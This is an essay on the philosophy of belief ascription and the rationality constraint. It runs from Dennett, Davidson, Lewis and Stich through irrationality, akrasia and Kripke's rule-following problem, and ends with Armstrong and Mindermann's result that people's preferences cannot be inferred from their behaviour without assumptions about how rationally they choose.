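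Dennett was willing to bet that if someone asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. The prediction relies on arithmetic and on the assumption that the mathematicians can answer correctly and want to. It uses no theory of how their minds work, and Dennett thought it would hold equally well for any Martians we could talk to.

This argument shows less than Dennett wanted. To predict what the mouse will do, we need it to draw one particular conclusion, not every conclusion that follows from its beliefs. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, point out that ascribing beliefs would still have some predictive value if creatures used modus ponens only 87 per cent of the time. The argument also concerns what makes ascriptions useful. An interpretivist can conclude that a hopelessly irrational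 creature has no beliefs, because on that view having beliefs is being interpretable. A representational realist could say instead that it has beliefs that don't help anyone predict its behavior.

Dennett also expected the assumption of rationality to be largely true. If natural selection has shaped the inhabitants of a distant planet, he argued, they will mostly respond to their surroundings in appropriate ways, so a visitor could work out what they need and start ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (first published in 1981), objected that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do best to conclude, wrongly, that all similar berries are poisonous. Even if selection did favour ways of thinking that usually produce true beliefs, these could include invalid short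 cuts that work in the animal's usual surroundings.

Fodor and Lepore add that any support evolution gave the rationality constraint would be of the wrong kind. The constraint is supposed to follow from what belief is, but whether selection has made a species' beliefs mostly true is a biological question.

### Davidson's argument from content

Davidson argued that a belief gets its content, including what it is about, from its place among many other beliefs. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), he considered the claim that some ancient people believed the earth was flat. The earth is a large, cool, solid body that circles a very hot star, and Davidson asked whether we can be certain that someone who believed none of this was thinking about the earth. In his view, a person can be wrong about something only if they have enough other true beliefs to determine what the mistaken belief is about.

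Davidson thought coherence was necessary for the same reason. If Sydney said that the fridge was both completely empty and full of beer, and saw no conflict, her listeners would begin to doubt that she meant "empty" by "empty".

The American philosopher W. V. Quine had made a similar point about translation. Suppose that speakers of an unknown language agree to every sentence of the form "*q* ka bu *q*". If "ka" meant "and" and "bu" meant "not", they would be accepting contradictions. Quine thought it more likely that the translator had made a mistake. Philosophers call this preference for interpretations that make speakers rational the principle of charity. Davidson applied it to beliefs as well as words, because an interpreter who starts from scratch knows neither what people believe nor what their words mean. If people say a certain word whenever it rains, this is evidence that the word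 means "rain" only on the assumption that they usually notice the weather.

If Davidson is right, the constraint doesn't depend on anyone's wish to make predictions, because without a largely coherent and true set of beliefs there would be no definite beliefs to ascribe. But he doesn't say precisely how many of the surrounding beliefs have to be true. The ancients walked on the earth and ploughed it, so it seems odd to say that their mistakes about astronomy kept them from having beliefs about it. Perhaps a belief can be about the earth because the earth causes it, whatever else the believer thinks. Fodor and Lepore want to leave room for a view like this, on which one belief can have its content independently of others. Davidson later said that in the most basic cases we must take a belief to be about what causes it, though he still held that no one can have one belief without having many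 others.

Davidson's argument also leaves room for a good deal of irrationality. It limits how much of a person's thinking can go wrong at once, but not how absurd a single belief can be. Someone with thousands of ordinary beliefs about fridges can also have an absurd one, and the ordinary beliefs help make the absurd one a belief about fridges.

Quine's translator may not need a special principle about rationality either. Suppose speakers accept "*p* ka *q*" when they accept *p* and reject *q*. If the translator takes "ka" to mean "or", she can predict their responses to many other sentences, whereas she can predict little if she takes it to mean "and" and calls the speakers irrational. The usual scientific preference for theories that predict more is enough to favour "or". The same preference could also favour an *uncharitable* translation. If the speakers treated "ka" as "and" in short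 sentences and went wrong only in long ones, the best theory might be that it means "and" and that long sentences confuse them.

### Lewis's argument from the meaning of "belief"

For Lewis, the constraint followed from an account of how words in theories get their meanings. Smithies and colleagues set out his argument in detail. In a shortened form, it runs:

1. A theoretical term gets its meaning from the causal role that a theory assigns to whatever the term names.
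2. "Belief" is a term of folk psychology, the theory that all of us implicitly use to predict and explain what people do.
3. So, by definition, anyone's beliefs play the role that folk psychology assigns to beliefs.
4. Beliefs can play this role only in someone who is at least minimally rational.
5. So, by definition, anyone who has beliefs is at least minimally rational.

A term from physics illustrates the first premise. A gluon is whatever plays the role described for gluons in particle physics. Physicists might have discovered that nothing plays that role, but they could not have discovered gluons that did something else. In support of the fourth premise, Lewis said that we have a "modicum of rationality" according to folk psychology. On that view, people act on their beliefs and desires, and base their beliefs on perception and reasoning.

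Representational realists can accept this argument, since the role is causal and states inside the head may fill it. Lewis also allowed that a state can be a belief if it comes close enough to playing the role.

An argument from definition is weak because someone can give up the word. Fodor and Lepore make this point against Dennett, who had called a system for false beliefs a conceptual impossibility, but it applies to Lewis too. Suppose that "belief" does mean something largely true or rational, and that our own states don't qualify. We might have "shmeliefs" instead, which have the content of beliefs and do what beliefs do, but which no definition requires to be rational. We would still have states that represented the world, and would only have been using the wrong name for them. To rule this out, a defender of the rationality constraint has to show that a state can't be *about* anything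 unless its owner is reasonably rational.

Davidson's argument was meant to show this, and Lewis had his own version. Lewis thought that what a person's states are about also depends on how well an interpretation makes sense of the person's behaviour. If that is right, no shmelief could be about a cat without any of the usual connections to seeing cats and avoiding them. The argument then rests on a disputed theory of content rather than on the meaning of "belief" alone.

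### How an intentional description breaks down

No real creature believes everything that follows from its beliefs, as Dennett acknowledged. He described what an interpreter does as the failures accumulate.

The first step is to make the rules of inference less general. Suppose the mouse avoids cats but walks straight into water, although it seems to see the water and to have learned that it should keep out. The interpreter can no longer say that the mouse follows modus ponens. Dennett suggests replacing modus ponens with special rules, one for each subject on which the mouse draws the right conclusion. The mouse now has a rule about cats and another about cheese, but none about water.

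These special rules make the mouse harder to predict. Modus ponens applied to anything the mouse might come to believe, including beliefs about things it had never met, but we can't use the special rules to predict what it will do about a snake. The mouse's behaviour also becomes weaker evidence of what it believes. If it walks into the water, it may have failed to draw the conclusion, failed to notice the water, or wanted to swim.

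By the time the interpreter gives up and adopts the design stance, the special rules may amount to a list of what the mouse does in each situation. The interpreter would then have no reason, under Bennett's unity condition, to mention beliefs. "It turns right when it sees a cat on the left" would cover the case as well as "it believes that there is a cat on the left".

Dennett compared this with the attitude that people sometimes take to the insane. His example was an asylum attendant manipulating a patient who obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. This must be very unlike ordinary conversation, but an attendant who gets the patient to eat by telling him not to is still relying on him to understand the words, know what would count as disobeying, and recognise food. An interpreter can take the design stance towards one peculiarity and still ascribe beliefs to predict everything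 else.

Dennett thought that scientists should move to the design stance whenever they can, even if the subject is perfectly rational. Explaining behaviour by ascribing beliefs assumes rationality, so it can't explain where rationality comes from. Dennett compared such an explanation to a loan. For example, a theory that describes one part of the brain as sending a message to another assumes that something in the brain can understand messages. The theorist repays the loan by explaining how that part works without assuming any intelligence.

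People who can talk create a further difficulty, because what they say is usually the best evidence of what they believe. Suppose someone sincerely asserts two contradictory things. We can tell him he can't mean what he is saying, which lets us still treat him as rational but overrules his own account. Or we can take him at his word and ascribe contradictory beliefs to him. Dennett thought neither choice was stable and that no coherent intentional description fits such a case. Asking the man to look inward would only produce more statements to interpret. A neuroscientist might predict every sentence the man would agree to, but in Dennett's view these sentences would express his beliefs only if they were reasonable enough as a set.

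### How much rationality is enough

The strongest possible constraint requires a believer to accept every logical consequence of their beliefs and hold no contradictory ones. No human could meet it. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated how long it would take to use a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false, to check a set of beliefs for consistency. With 138 logically independent beliefs, the table has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would need more than twenty billion years.

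Cherniak therefore defended what he called minimal rationality. Someone with a given set of beliefs and desires must do some, but not necessarily all, of the things that seem appropriate in light of them. They must likewise draw some, but not necessarily all, of the sound conclusions and remove some of the contradictions. This condition allows for forgetful and careless believers but excludes a creature that never draws any conclusions. An interpreter can't tell from the condition alone which conclusions to expect, so Cherniak added a psychological theory of which inferences people find easy and which beliefs they are likely to have in mind at the time.

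Dennett had already objected to fixing a minimum standard of rationality. He imagined a large population of poor chess players who make, on average, three illegal moves per game that neither player notices. We would say that they play chess and sometimes break its rules without getting caught, not that they play a different game with an "Official Tolerance Rule" that allows three illegal moves. Similarly, he thought, when people miss a consequence of their beliefs, no rule excuses them from believing it.

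This is a good reason not to put the tolerance into the norm, but the analogy also supports the other side. The players are still playing chess despite their illegal moves. If every second move were illegal, a spectator might decide that they were playing something else, or nothing. So we can leave the rules of chess unchanged and still ask how many illegal moves a game can contain before it stops being chess. Lewis thought that folk psychology sets the limit for belief, so a person must be rational enough for ordinary explanations in terms of beliefs and desires to work reliably. Smithies and colleagues accept that any such threshold will be vague and vary with context, but think that the constraint risks becoming empty without some answer.

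Other versions compare the believer with the interpreter. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a "principle of humanity", which favours interpretations on which a person's beliefs and desires relate to one another and to the world much as ours do. He imagined that Paul arrives at a party and remarks that the man with a martini is a philosopher. Paul can see a man with a martini glass, but the glass contains water and the man is not a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party in the garden, out of Paul's sight. An interpreter who wanted Paul's beliefs to be true would take him to mean the man in the garden. Grandy's principle gives the more sensible result that Paul is wrong about the man in front of him, since anyone might have made that mistake.

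Stich also thought that we ascribe beliefs by comparing people with ourselves. In his view, to say that someone believes it is raining is to say that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead *us* to say sincerely, "It's raining." One way the states can be similar is in the conclusions they lead to. If someone's conclusions are very different from ours, we have no comfortable way of saying what they believe. This explains why we have trouble describing the beliefs of extremely irrational people, but can easily describe mistakes that we could have made ourselves.

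Stich illustrated the difference with two factory workers. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that causes an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a warning, but deriving it required a theorem that a Cambridge professor proved six months later. Nobody would blame Oscar for not believing the equation. Otto has memorised an instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. He sees the light flash and does nothing. If he says he remembered the instruction and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to order an evacuation, we will look for a hidden motive. Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they knew, but only Otto's failure is hard to imagine in ourselves.

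This standard makes ascriptions depend on who is making them. Fodor and Lepore describe a three-year-old who hears his father talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction and realises that his father has beliefs about it that the child himself couldn't express. The child is surely right. But if a belief had to be a state that would lead the child to say the same thing, there could be no such belief for him to think about. We may usually choose words for other people's beliefs by comparing those people with ourselves, but the comparison doesn't seem to be what makes it true that they have the beliefs.

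### Stich's dilemma

Stich accused Dennett of alternating between a hard line and a soft line on how rational a believer has to be, and argued that neither was adequate.

On the hard line, believers are perfectly rational, and talk of irrational beliefs is incoherent. Stich's counterexample is an astronaut who sends his craft into a spin by setting the controls wrongly. Perhaps his computer was down and he miscalculated the setting by hand, or perhaps he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he knew was close. Both explanations are ordinary, and both mention his beliefs. If only an ideally rational system could have beliefs, nobody would strictly have any, and neither these explanations nor psychologists' experiments on errors of reasoning would make sense.

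On the soft line, there are many imperfect stances, each allowing for particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning, and the interpreter can adopt whichever predicts best. This makes sense of the astronaut. But the predictions now depend on observations of how people actually think, and it is no longer clear what the ideal of rationality contributes. Dennett had argued that we must assume rationality because nothing else would rule out the stupid prediction. If knowledge of people's habits can rule it out, and can sometimes show that it is the right one, his argument is much weaker.

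Stich preferred the soft line but thought it would be better without the ideal of rationality, because he doubted that anyone knew what the ideal was. Logic and decision theory don't tell us whether Descartes should have believed his own theory that vortices carry the planets around. Nor do they tell us whether a frog, when a fly passes, should believe that there is a fly, that there is food, or that something tasty will arrive if it flicks its tongue.

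The soft line is a little less damaging than this suggests. An engineer who corrects a calculation for friction still relies on the laws of motion. In another paper from the same period, which Stich quotes, Dennett granted that people learn much about one another from experience, but insisted that they add this knowledge to a framework of rationality. We may know from experience that the astronaut is forgetful, but to predict what he will do once he has forgotten the asteroid, we still ask what it would make sense to do if there were no asteroid.

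### Dennett's reply

Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, rejected the choice by denying that rationality means following the rules in a logic textbook. He agreed that Oscar shows what is wrong with requiring people to believe everything their beliefs imply. He didn't require perfect consistency either, since anyone whose main aim was to root out contradictions would have no time for anything else. He cited the social scientist Herbert Simon, who argued that it is often rational to settle for an answer that is good enough, so a shortcut can be logically invalid and still be a sensible way to think.

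Dennett compared logic and decision theory to a dictionary or a grammar book, because we can appeal to these theories when we criticise somebody but can also decide that the theories are wrong. He did not define "rational". He used it as a general term of approval for ways of thinking, and said that we ultimately have to rely on shared intuitions about what makes sense.

Dennett also argued that comparing others with ourselves is not a real alternative to assuming they are rational. To find out what I would believe in your position, I usually consider what it would be right to believe there. Stich asks what he would do in someone else's position, and Dennett asks what that person ought to do, but they will nearly always reach the same answer. Dennett doubted that someone who knew he was prone to a particular fallacy would automatically assume that everyone else was prone to it too.

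This deals with the first half of the dilemma, because human beings can be rational in Dennett's looser sense. But it makes the constraint much less definite. If "rational" covers whatever we can make sense of, then saying that believers must be rational is close to saying that we can't interpret people we can't make sense of. That claim still explains the difficulty with Otto, but it doesn't help much with simple mistakes. In Stich's example, a boy gives the wrong change at a lemonade stand, and everyone understands what has happened without thinking that the boy was being rational.

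### Whether prediction needs rationality at all

Fodor and Lepore argue that no one has shown that a norm of rationality is part of ascribing beliefs. They point out that we often predict people's behaviour by expecting them to be irrational. A chess player may keep falling for knight forks, in which a single knight attacks two pieces at once. An opponent who knows this can expect him to fall for another without knowing what is wrong with the way he plans his moves. We can also predict that the Moon will look larger to people when it is near the horizon, even though psychologists disagree about whether this illusion involves any unconscious reasoning, let alone good reasoning.

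People can predict even sensible behaviour without assuming that the person behaving is rational. A customer who expects tomorrow's newspaper needs to know only that the newsboy intends to bring it and that people generally do what they intend. The customer may never have considered whether delivering newspapers is a rational choice for the newsboy. Sailors on the Atlantic coast of the United States likewise predict the summer wind without knowing what causes it.

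Fodor and Lepore call regularities of this kind intentional laws. They are laws about mental states, and like most laws outside physics they have exceptions. If one mental state reliably leads to another, or to an action, we can predict the second from the first whether or not the step is rational. Dennett's argument that prediction requires an assumption of rationality therefore works only if there are no such laws. Davidson denied that there are strict laws about the mind, but he based this on the claim that rationality governs the ascription of beliefs, so it would be circular to defend that claim with his conclusion.

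They also question what would follow if interpreters did have to assume rationality. Dennett thought the assumption was an idealisation, so ascribing beliefs always involved some interpretation as well as fact. But if prediction requires only moderate rationality, people may really have it. The assumption would then be true, and relying on it would be no reason to think beliefs are less than fully real.

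A defender of the constraint can reply that we have to know what someone believes before we can apply a law about beliefs. The chess player counts as falling for a fork only if he knows how the pieces move, wants to win and hadn't meant to sacrifice anything. Our evidence for all this is that most of his moves make sense. If he moved pieces at random, he would lose some of them to knights, but nobody would say that he had overlooked a threat. Fodor and Lepore anticipate the suggestion that such predictions work only against a background of rationality, and answer that nobody has yet given an argument for it. The chess example partly supports such an argument, but the background it requires is mostly sensible moves, not the perfect rationality with which Dennett began.

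## How to tell a mistake from an unusual belief or aim

A chess player who loses a piece to a knight fork may have overlooked the threat, misunderstood how knights move or wanted to lose. Interpreting a strange act requires choosing between explanations like these, and someone who chooses carelessly can defend almost any ascription of belief against the evidence.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

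A boy sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass. A customer pays with a quarter (25 cents), and the boy gives back 11 cents instead of 13. Stich, who used a case like this against Dennett, said his first thought would be that the boy wasn't yet very good at doing sums in his head. He would not start with what the boy knew or wanted, as Dennett thought interpreters usually do, and assume, for example, that the boy thought quarters were worth only 23 cents or meant to cheat the customer.

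The customer has at least seven explanations to choose from:

| Diagnosis | Applied to the boy | What would support it | When it becomes an empty excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | He thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents | He goes wrong by two cents whenever someone pays with a quarter | The belief explains this one act and nothing else |
| Unusual aim | He wants to keep two cents | He never gives too much change, and short-changes people who aren't looking | Whatever he does counts as what he wanted |
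| Different meaning | By "change" he means what is left after a tip | He and his friends use the word this way elsewhere | Every wrong answer gets a new meaning |
| Slip | He lost count | His errors are rare, go in both directions, and he corrects them | Every failure counts as a slip, however regular |
| Divided mind | He half knows the change is short, but his wish for money makes him believe it is right | He checks his sums only when an error would cost him money | Every conflict gets a new part of the mind |
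| Competence error | He has learned subtraction wrongly | The same kind of sum goes wrong in the same way, even when he takes his time | The faulty method is only a list of his wrong answers |
| No belief about the change | He is a toddler playing shop and hands over any two coins | The price and the payment make no difference to what he hands over | The interpreter uses it for anyone who is hard to understand |

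Psychologists call a slip a performance error. It comes from temporary limits such as fatigue, inattention or lack of memory, while the underlying ability is sound. A competence error comes from a defect in the underlying way of reasoning.

If the boy made a slip, he presumably believed, falsely, that he had given the right change. Dennett pointed out in his reply to Stich that when the customer shows the boy his error, we expect him to look surprised, blush, apologise and hand over two cents. He would be surprised only if he had thought the change was right, and he would hardly blush if he didn't mind cheating people.

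It is harder to find a false belief that led him to this one. He might have believed that 25 minus 12 is 11, that a quarter is worth 23 cents, that the lemonade cost 14 cents, or that the coins in his hand came to 13. If the customer asks him about each of these and he answers correctly, he probably had no such belief before the sale. But he may still have thought "eleven" for half a second. His answers can't show what he thought at the time, because questioning him now makes him do the sum again.

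Perhaps the mistake involved no further belief. If the boy lost his place while counting, he still knew about coins and prices, but something interfered with his use of that knowledge. A representational realist could say that whether he briefly believed that 25 minus 12 is 11 depends on whether a state with that content guided his hand. An interpretivist could say that if nothing he does or would do favours one candidate belief over the others, there is no fact about which one he held.

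Dennett thought that ascribing beliefs could not by itself predict lapses. In a footnote that Stich quotes, he says that everyday predictions such as "he'll forget about your knight once you move the queen" rest on rough generalisations about human frailty. He thought that giving these predictions rigorous support would turn them into predictions from the design or physical stance. On this view, an interpreter who diagnoses a slip relies on a little knowledge of the mechanism.

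### Strange beliefs and strange aims

Much of what people call irrational is sensible given the person's beliefs and desires. Davidson (1982), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, gave the example of trying to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. Mathematicians have proved this impossible, but trying is sensible if you don't know that. He also found nothing puzzling about people who try to climb Everest without oxygen after considering all the facts they can find and everything they want.

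Stich describes a man, Brown, who collects spiders, although they are worth nothing and he doesn't find them pretty. Despite disliking hot weather, he arranges to spend his holiday hunting spiders in Nevada because he wants a specimen of a desert species. His aim is unusual, but it explains his destination, the equipment he packs and his disappointment if he comes home with nothing. An aim that somebody invented to explain only the flight to Nevada would not explain the equipment or the disappointment.

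Another of Stich's characters, Smith, knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives. He stares at a chocolate bar at the checkout for a minute, then buys it and gobbles it down. Ignorance can't explain his choice. We could say that he thought the chocolate was worth a week of pain, and that might be the best explanation if he cheerfully did the same every month. But if he thought at the checkout that he was being a fool, this explanation removes the irrationality only by ignoring what he thought.

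### A mental cause that is no reason

Davidson's main example came from Freud. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch and throws it into a hedge so nobody else trips on it. On the tram home, he thinks the branch may be sticking out of the hedge and still be a danger. He gets off, goes back and puts the branch where he found it. An onlooker who saw only the beginning and the end would think this senseless, but the man had a reason for every step. For Davidson, a belief and a desire explain an action only if they cause it and show what the person saw in it.

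Now suppose the man judges that, all things considered, going back isn't worth the time and trouble, and goes back anyway. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. Davidson considered three earlier accounts. Plato's Socrates thought nobody willingly does what they know to be worse, so the man must be ignorant of something. A second account attributes the act to an alien force, as when Medea begs her own hand not to murder her children. Aristotle suggested that such a person is temporarily unaware of part of what he knows. Davidson accepted that the second and third accounts fit some cases, but the man on the tram may be acting intentionally, remember everything relevant and think himself foolish.

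According to Davidson, the man weighs his wish to move the branch as a reason for going back and finds it too weak, but the same wish then makes him ignore his own principle that he should do what he judges best. The wish gives him a motive for ignoring the principle but is not an argument against it.

Wishful thinking is a simpler case. A young man believes he has shapely calves because he wants to have them. He has a reason to want the belief, because it gives him pleasure. But his wish is not evidence about his legs, so one mental state has caused another without being a reason for it.

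For Davidson, it matters that the cause is mental. If a passing bird makes somebody believe an aeroplane is passing, the belief is false but not irrational. If a neuroscientist describes the young man's wish only as electrical activity, the description leaves out what is wrong with his belief, because electrical activity is neither a good nor a bad reason for believing something. A mechanistic description could therefore explain how the young man came to his belief without showing that it was irrational.

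One person's mental state can easily cause another person's without being a reason for it. Suppose a woman wants her neighbour to come into her garden, so she grows a beautiful flower there, and he comes in to look at it. Her wish caused his visit, but it was not his reason for coming, and he may know nothing about it. Davidson proposed that a state in one part of a mind can similarly cause a state in another part without being a reason for it. On his view, each part is more consistent than the whole person. He did not think of the parts as little people, and he allowed them to overlap.

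The philosopher John Heil thought Davidson's division of the mind more complicated than necessary. In his view, a desire may simply move someone more strongly than he thinks it should. Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, replies that Heil has described akrasia (acting against one's best judgement) without explaining how a single mind can accept both the principle of acting on that judgement and a decision that contradicts the principle. Ota (太田, 2005), in *不合理な信念はいかにして説明されるか* ("How are irrational beliefs explained?"), objects that dividing the mind conflicts with Davidson's own view that each belief depends on its connections with the person's other beliefs, and proposes motivated irrationality as a simpler explanation.

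Heil's account seems enough to explain Smith and his chocolate. A divided mind is a better diagnosis when each part explains several things the person does. The young man might buy shorts to show off his calves, but also avoid mirrors and refuse to let a tailor measure his legs. His belief about his calves explains the shorts, while his other behavior suggests that he also suspects the truth.

An interpreter who is free to divide a mind into parts can remove any contradiction from it. If somebody believes that a shop is both open and closed, the interpreter can say that one part of her believes it is open, another believes it is closed, and each part is rational. Davidson warned that if we explain irrationality too well, we turn it into "a concealed form of rationality". He also warned that ascribing incoherence too readily removes the background of sensible thought against which anything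 counts as irrational.

### When a wrong answer is right under another rule

Suppose the boy at the lemonade stand raises his price to 17 cents. He now gives 12 cents change from a quarter instead of 8, and at school he writes that 42 minus 18 is 36. In each column he takes the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. His teacher will say that he makes a competence error in subtraction. But he also makes no mistakes at all in a different operation, which consists of writing down the difference between the digits in each column. (This fault would not explain the missing two cents in the original case, since 25 minus 12 comes out as 13 either way.)

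The American philosopher Saul Kripke made this problem famous in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes somebody who has so far added only numbers smaller than 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*, which works like this:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

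All the person's earlier answers fit both rules. If they meant plus, 125 is right, but if they meant quus, the answer should have been 5. In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, Jackman notes that the choice of 57 doesn't matter, because for everyone there is some number larger than any they have added. So nobody can tell whether an answer is a mistake without knowing which rule the person was trying to follow.

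A natural reply, that people mean whichever rule fits the answers they would give, has trouble accounting for systematic errors. It implies that somebody who would have said "125" if asked last year meant plus. But the boy with the 17-cent lemonade would say "12" every time, so on this view he means the column-by-column operation and never makes a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists systematic errors as one of three problems for the reply. The others are that nobody has dispositions to add numbers too large to think about, and that what people mean by a word is supposed to determine how they *ought* to use it, not only how they will.

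*Meaning, mistake and miscalculation* defends a more elaborate version of this reply. People are disposed to keep their answers consistent with one another, as well as to give certain answers. If the boy sees that 12 and 17 make 29, not 25, and crosses out his 12, he was trying to subtract and made a mistake. If he sees no conflict and never will, the case for calling it an error is weaker. The paper also argues that for many ordinary words, nobody could be disposed to make systematic mistakes. If a woman still calls bowls "cups" after looking carefully, whatever anyone tells her, she probably uses the word for more things than other people do.

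How the boy uses his answers is also evidence. If he gives back what is left of the customer's quarter, and is upset when the cash box is short at the end of the day, he needs to subtract. A determined sceptic can reinterpret "what is left" and "short" as well, and Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means. Few interpreters go that far, but even marking homework requires assuming that the child is trying to do the sum on the page.

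### Separating what people want from how badly they choose

Computer scientists have tried to write programs that infer what people want from what they do. Most of these programs assume that people choose well, apart from random errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that we can infer very little about what people want without such an assumption.

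They describe a person by two functions. The *reward* gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, for how much the person wants to do it. The *planner* turns any reward into a *policy*, which specifies what the person does in each situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A planner *p* and a reward *R* fit a policy π if

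*p*(*R*) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that haven't arisen, so more observation won't help. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the same policy. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour rules out no hypothesis about what they want.

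Suppose a man at a works canteen always picks cake over salad. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy, and they apply to him as follows:

- He is perfectly rational and loves cake. The reward is 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- He would rather have salad but always makes the worst choice. The reward is −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the *lowest* reward.
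- He is a creature of habit with no preferences. The reward is always 0, and the planner makes him do what he does regardless.

These interpretations are trivial because they only restate what he does. McGregor and colleagues proved something similar for ideally rational agents, but here the observer also doesn't know how rational the man is. None of the three pairs separates his mistakes from the rest of what he does, so we can't use any of them to say that he wanted to catch the 8.15 train and missed it. According to the first, he wants to do everything he does, including spilling his coffee; according to the second, everything he does is a mistake; and according to the third, there is nothing he could get wrong.

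Someone who wants to help the man has to choose between these interpretations, because if the second is right, she should bring him salad. The computer scientist Tom Everitt and his colleagues showed that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward by which her choices lose at least half as much as the worst possible choices could. If she assumes nothing about the man's planner, she can't rule out that this reward is his.

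### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. They proved that the three trivial pairs are always among the simplest.

This is because a program that contains the simplest pair fitting the man's behaviour can apply that pair's planner to its reward to get his policy. A few more lines can turn the policy into any of the trivial pairs, for example by giving a reward of 1 for following the policy. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the extra lines take a thousand, no trivial pair needs more than 1,001,000 bits.

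Their next result applies to every pair, including sensible ones. For any planner *p*, they define a reversed planner −*p*, which treats each reward as *p* would treat its opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward then leaves the policy unchanged:

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*).

Suppose the best account of the man is that he likes cake, is trying to lose weight and has little self-control. Another account fits his behavior equally well, namely that he dislikes cake, is trying to gain weight and chooses as if all his preferences were reversed. This second account is hardly longer, since a program needs only a few more symbols to reverse the planner and the reward.

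Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the sensible pair is *more* complex than the trivial ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes what each person would pay, but a sensible pair must also specify how much of each offer came from liking the item and how much from the irrelevant number.

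The conjecture may be false. People's brains seem to work out how to get what they want, so the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might contain something like that person's aims and biases. But the trivial pairs would still be almost as short, so simplicity would be only a slight reason to prefer the sensible pair. Description length also depends on the choice of language, and Armstrong and Mindermann rely on an informal idea of which languages are reasonable.

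The proofs also show a limit of Dennett's compression test. A trivial interpretation fails the test if it lists every movement, but these trivial pairs can instead use the shortest description of the man's behaviour, however that description works. Compression can show that there is a pattern in what he does, but not which part of the pattern comes from what he wants and which from how he chooses.

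### Adding beliefs to the problem

Armstrong and Mindermann included false beliefs in the planner. Treating beliefs separately makes it easier to see how many explanations fit. Suppose the man cares only about his health, either wanting to be healthy or wanting to be ill. He believes either that cake is the healthier dish or that salad is, and he picks either the best dish by his own lights or the worst. There are eight combinations, and four of them lead him to pick cake:

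| What he wants | Which dish he thinks is healthier | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Cake | Picks the best |
| Illness | Salad | Picks the best |
| Health | Salad | Picks the worst |
| Illness | Cake | Picks the worst |

Any two of these combinations differ in exactly two respects, and the two differences cancel out.

His doctor could show him good evidence that cake is the less healthy dish. If he wants health, thought cake was healthier and chooses the best means to his aim, he will switch to salad. He will also switch if he wants illness, thought cake was healthier and chooses the worst means to his aim, because cake is now the best means to illness. In the other two cases he already thought cake was less healthy, so he will go on eating it. The doctor therefore learns what he believed about the two dishes, but not whether he wants health and chooses well or wants illness and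 chooses badly. No test of his behaviour could separate these two explanations, because reversing both his aim and how he chooses leaves his behaviour unchanged.

Even the result about his beliefs depends on assuming that he accepts good evidence. A man who took all evidence for a claim as evidence against it would react differently in all four cases.

### Whether anything can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which knowledge of the mechanism helps. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he has both remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding, so they will compare hands and the winner will take the money. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have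 judged from his confidence that he will.

Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each possibility. One estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. Someone reading Alice's program could tell what she wanted only if they knew that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really stands for that. Quantities in a brain have no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what they stand for by seeing what raises them, what lowers them and what they affect.

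The man's brain could also show whether he chooses out of habit. If making cake taste of soap leads him to order something else, his planner takes account of what he likes. It is harder to separate what he wants from how he chooses. Suppose neuroscientists find a signal that is stronger for cake than for salad, and that he always takes the dish with the stronger signal. The same wiring fits two explanations. The signal could measure how much he wants each dish, in which case he chooses well, or how much he dislikes each dish, in which case he chooses perversely.

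A theory of desire can exclude the second account. If functionalists are right about desire, a state that led him to choose cake every day of his life could not be a desire for salad. The rationality constraint also excludes this account, because it rules out anyone who always does what he himself considers worst. But neither principle determines how much of an imperfect person's behaviour comes from bias and how much from unusual tastes.

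In ordinary life, the best evidence is often what people do after someone corrects them. If the boy at the lemonade stand made a slip, he will fix it and do better with the next customer. If his method is faulty, he may accept that this answer was wrong and then get the next sum wrong in the same way. If he is cheating, he may hand over the two cents and try again with a less attentive customer. It also helps to challenge some of his correct answers, because if he takes those back just as readily, he is only trying to please.

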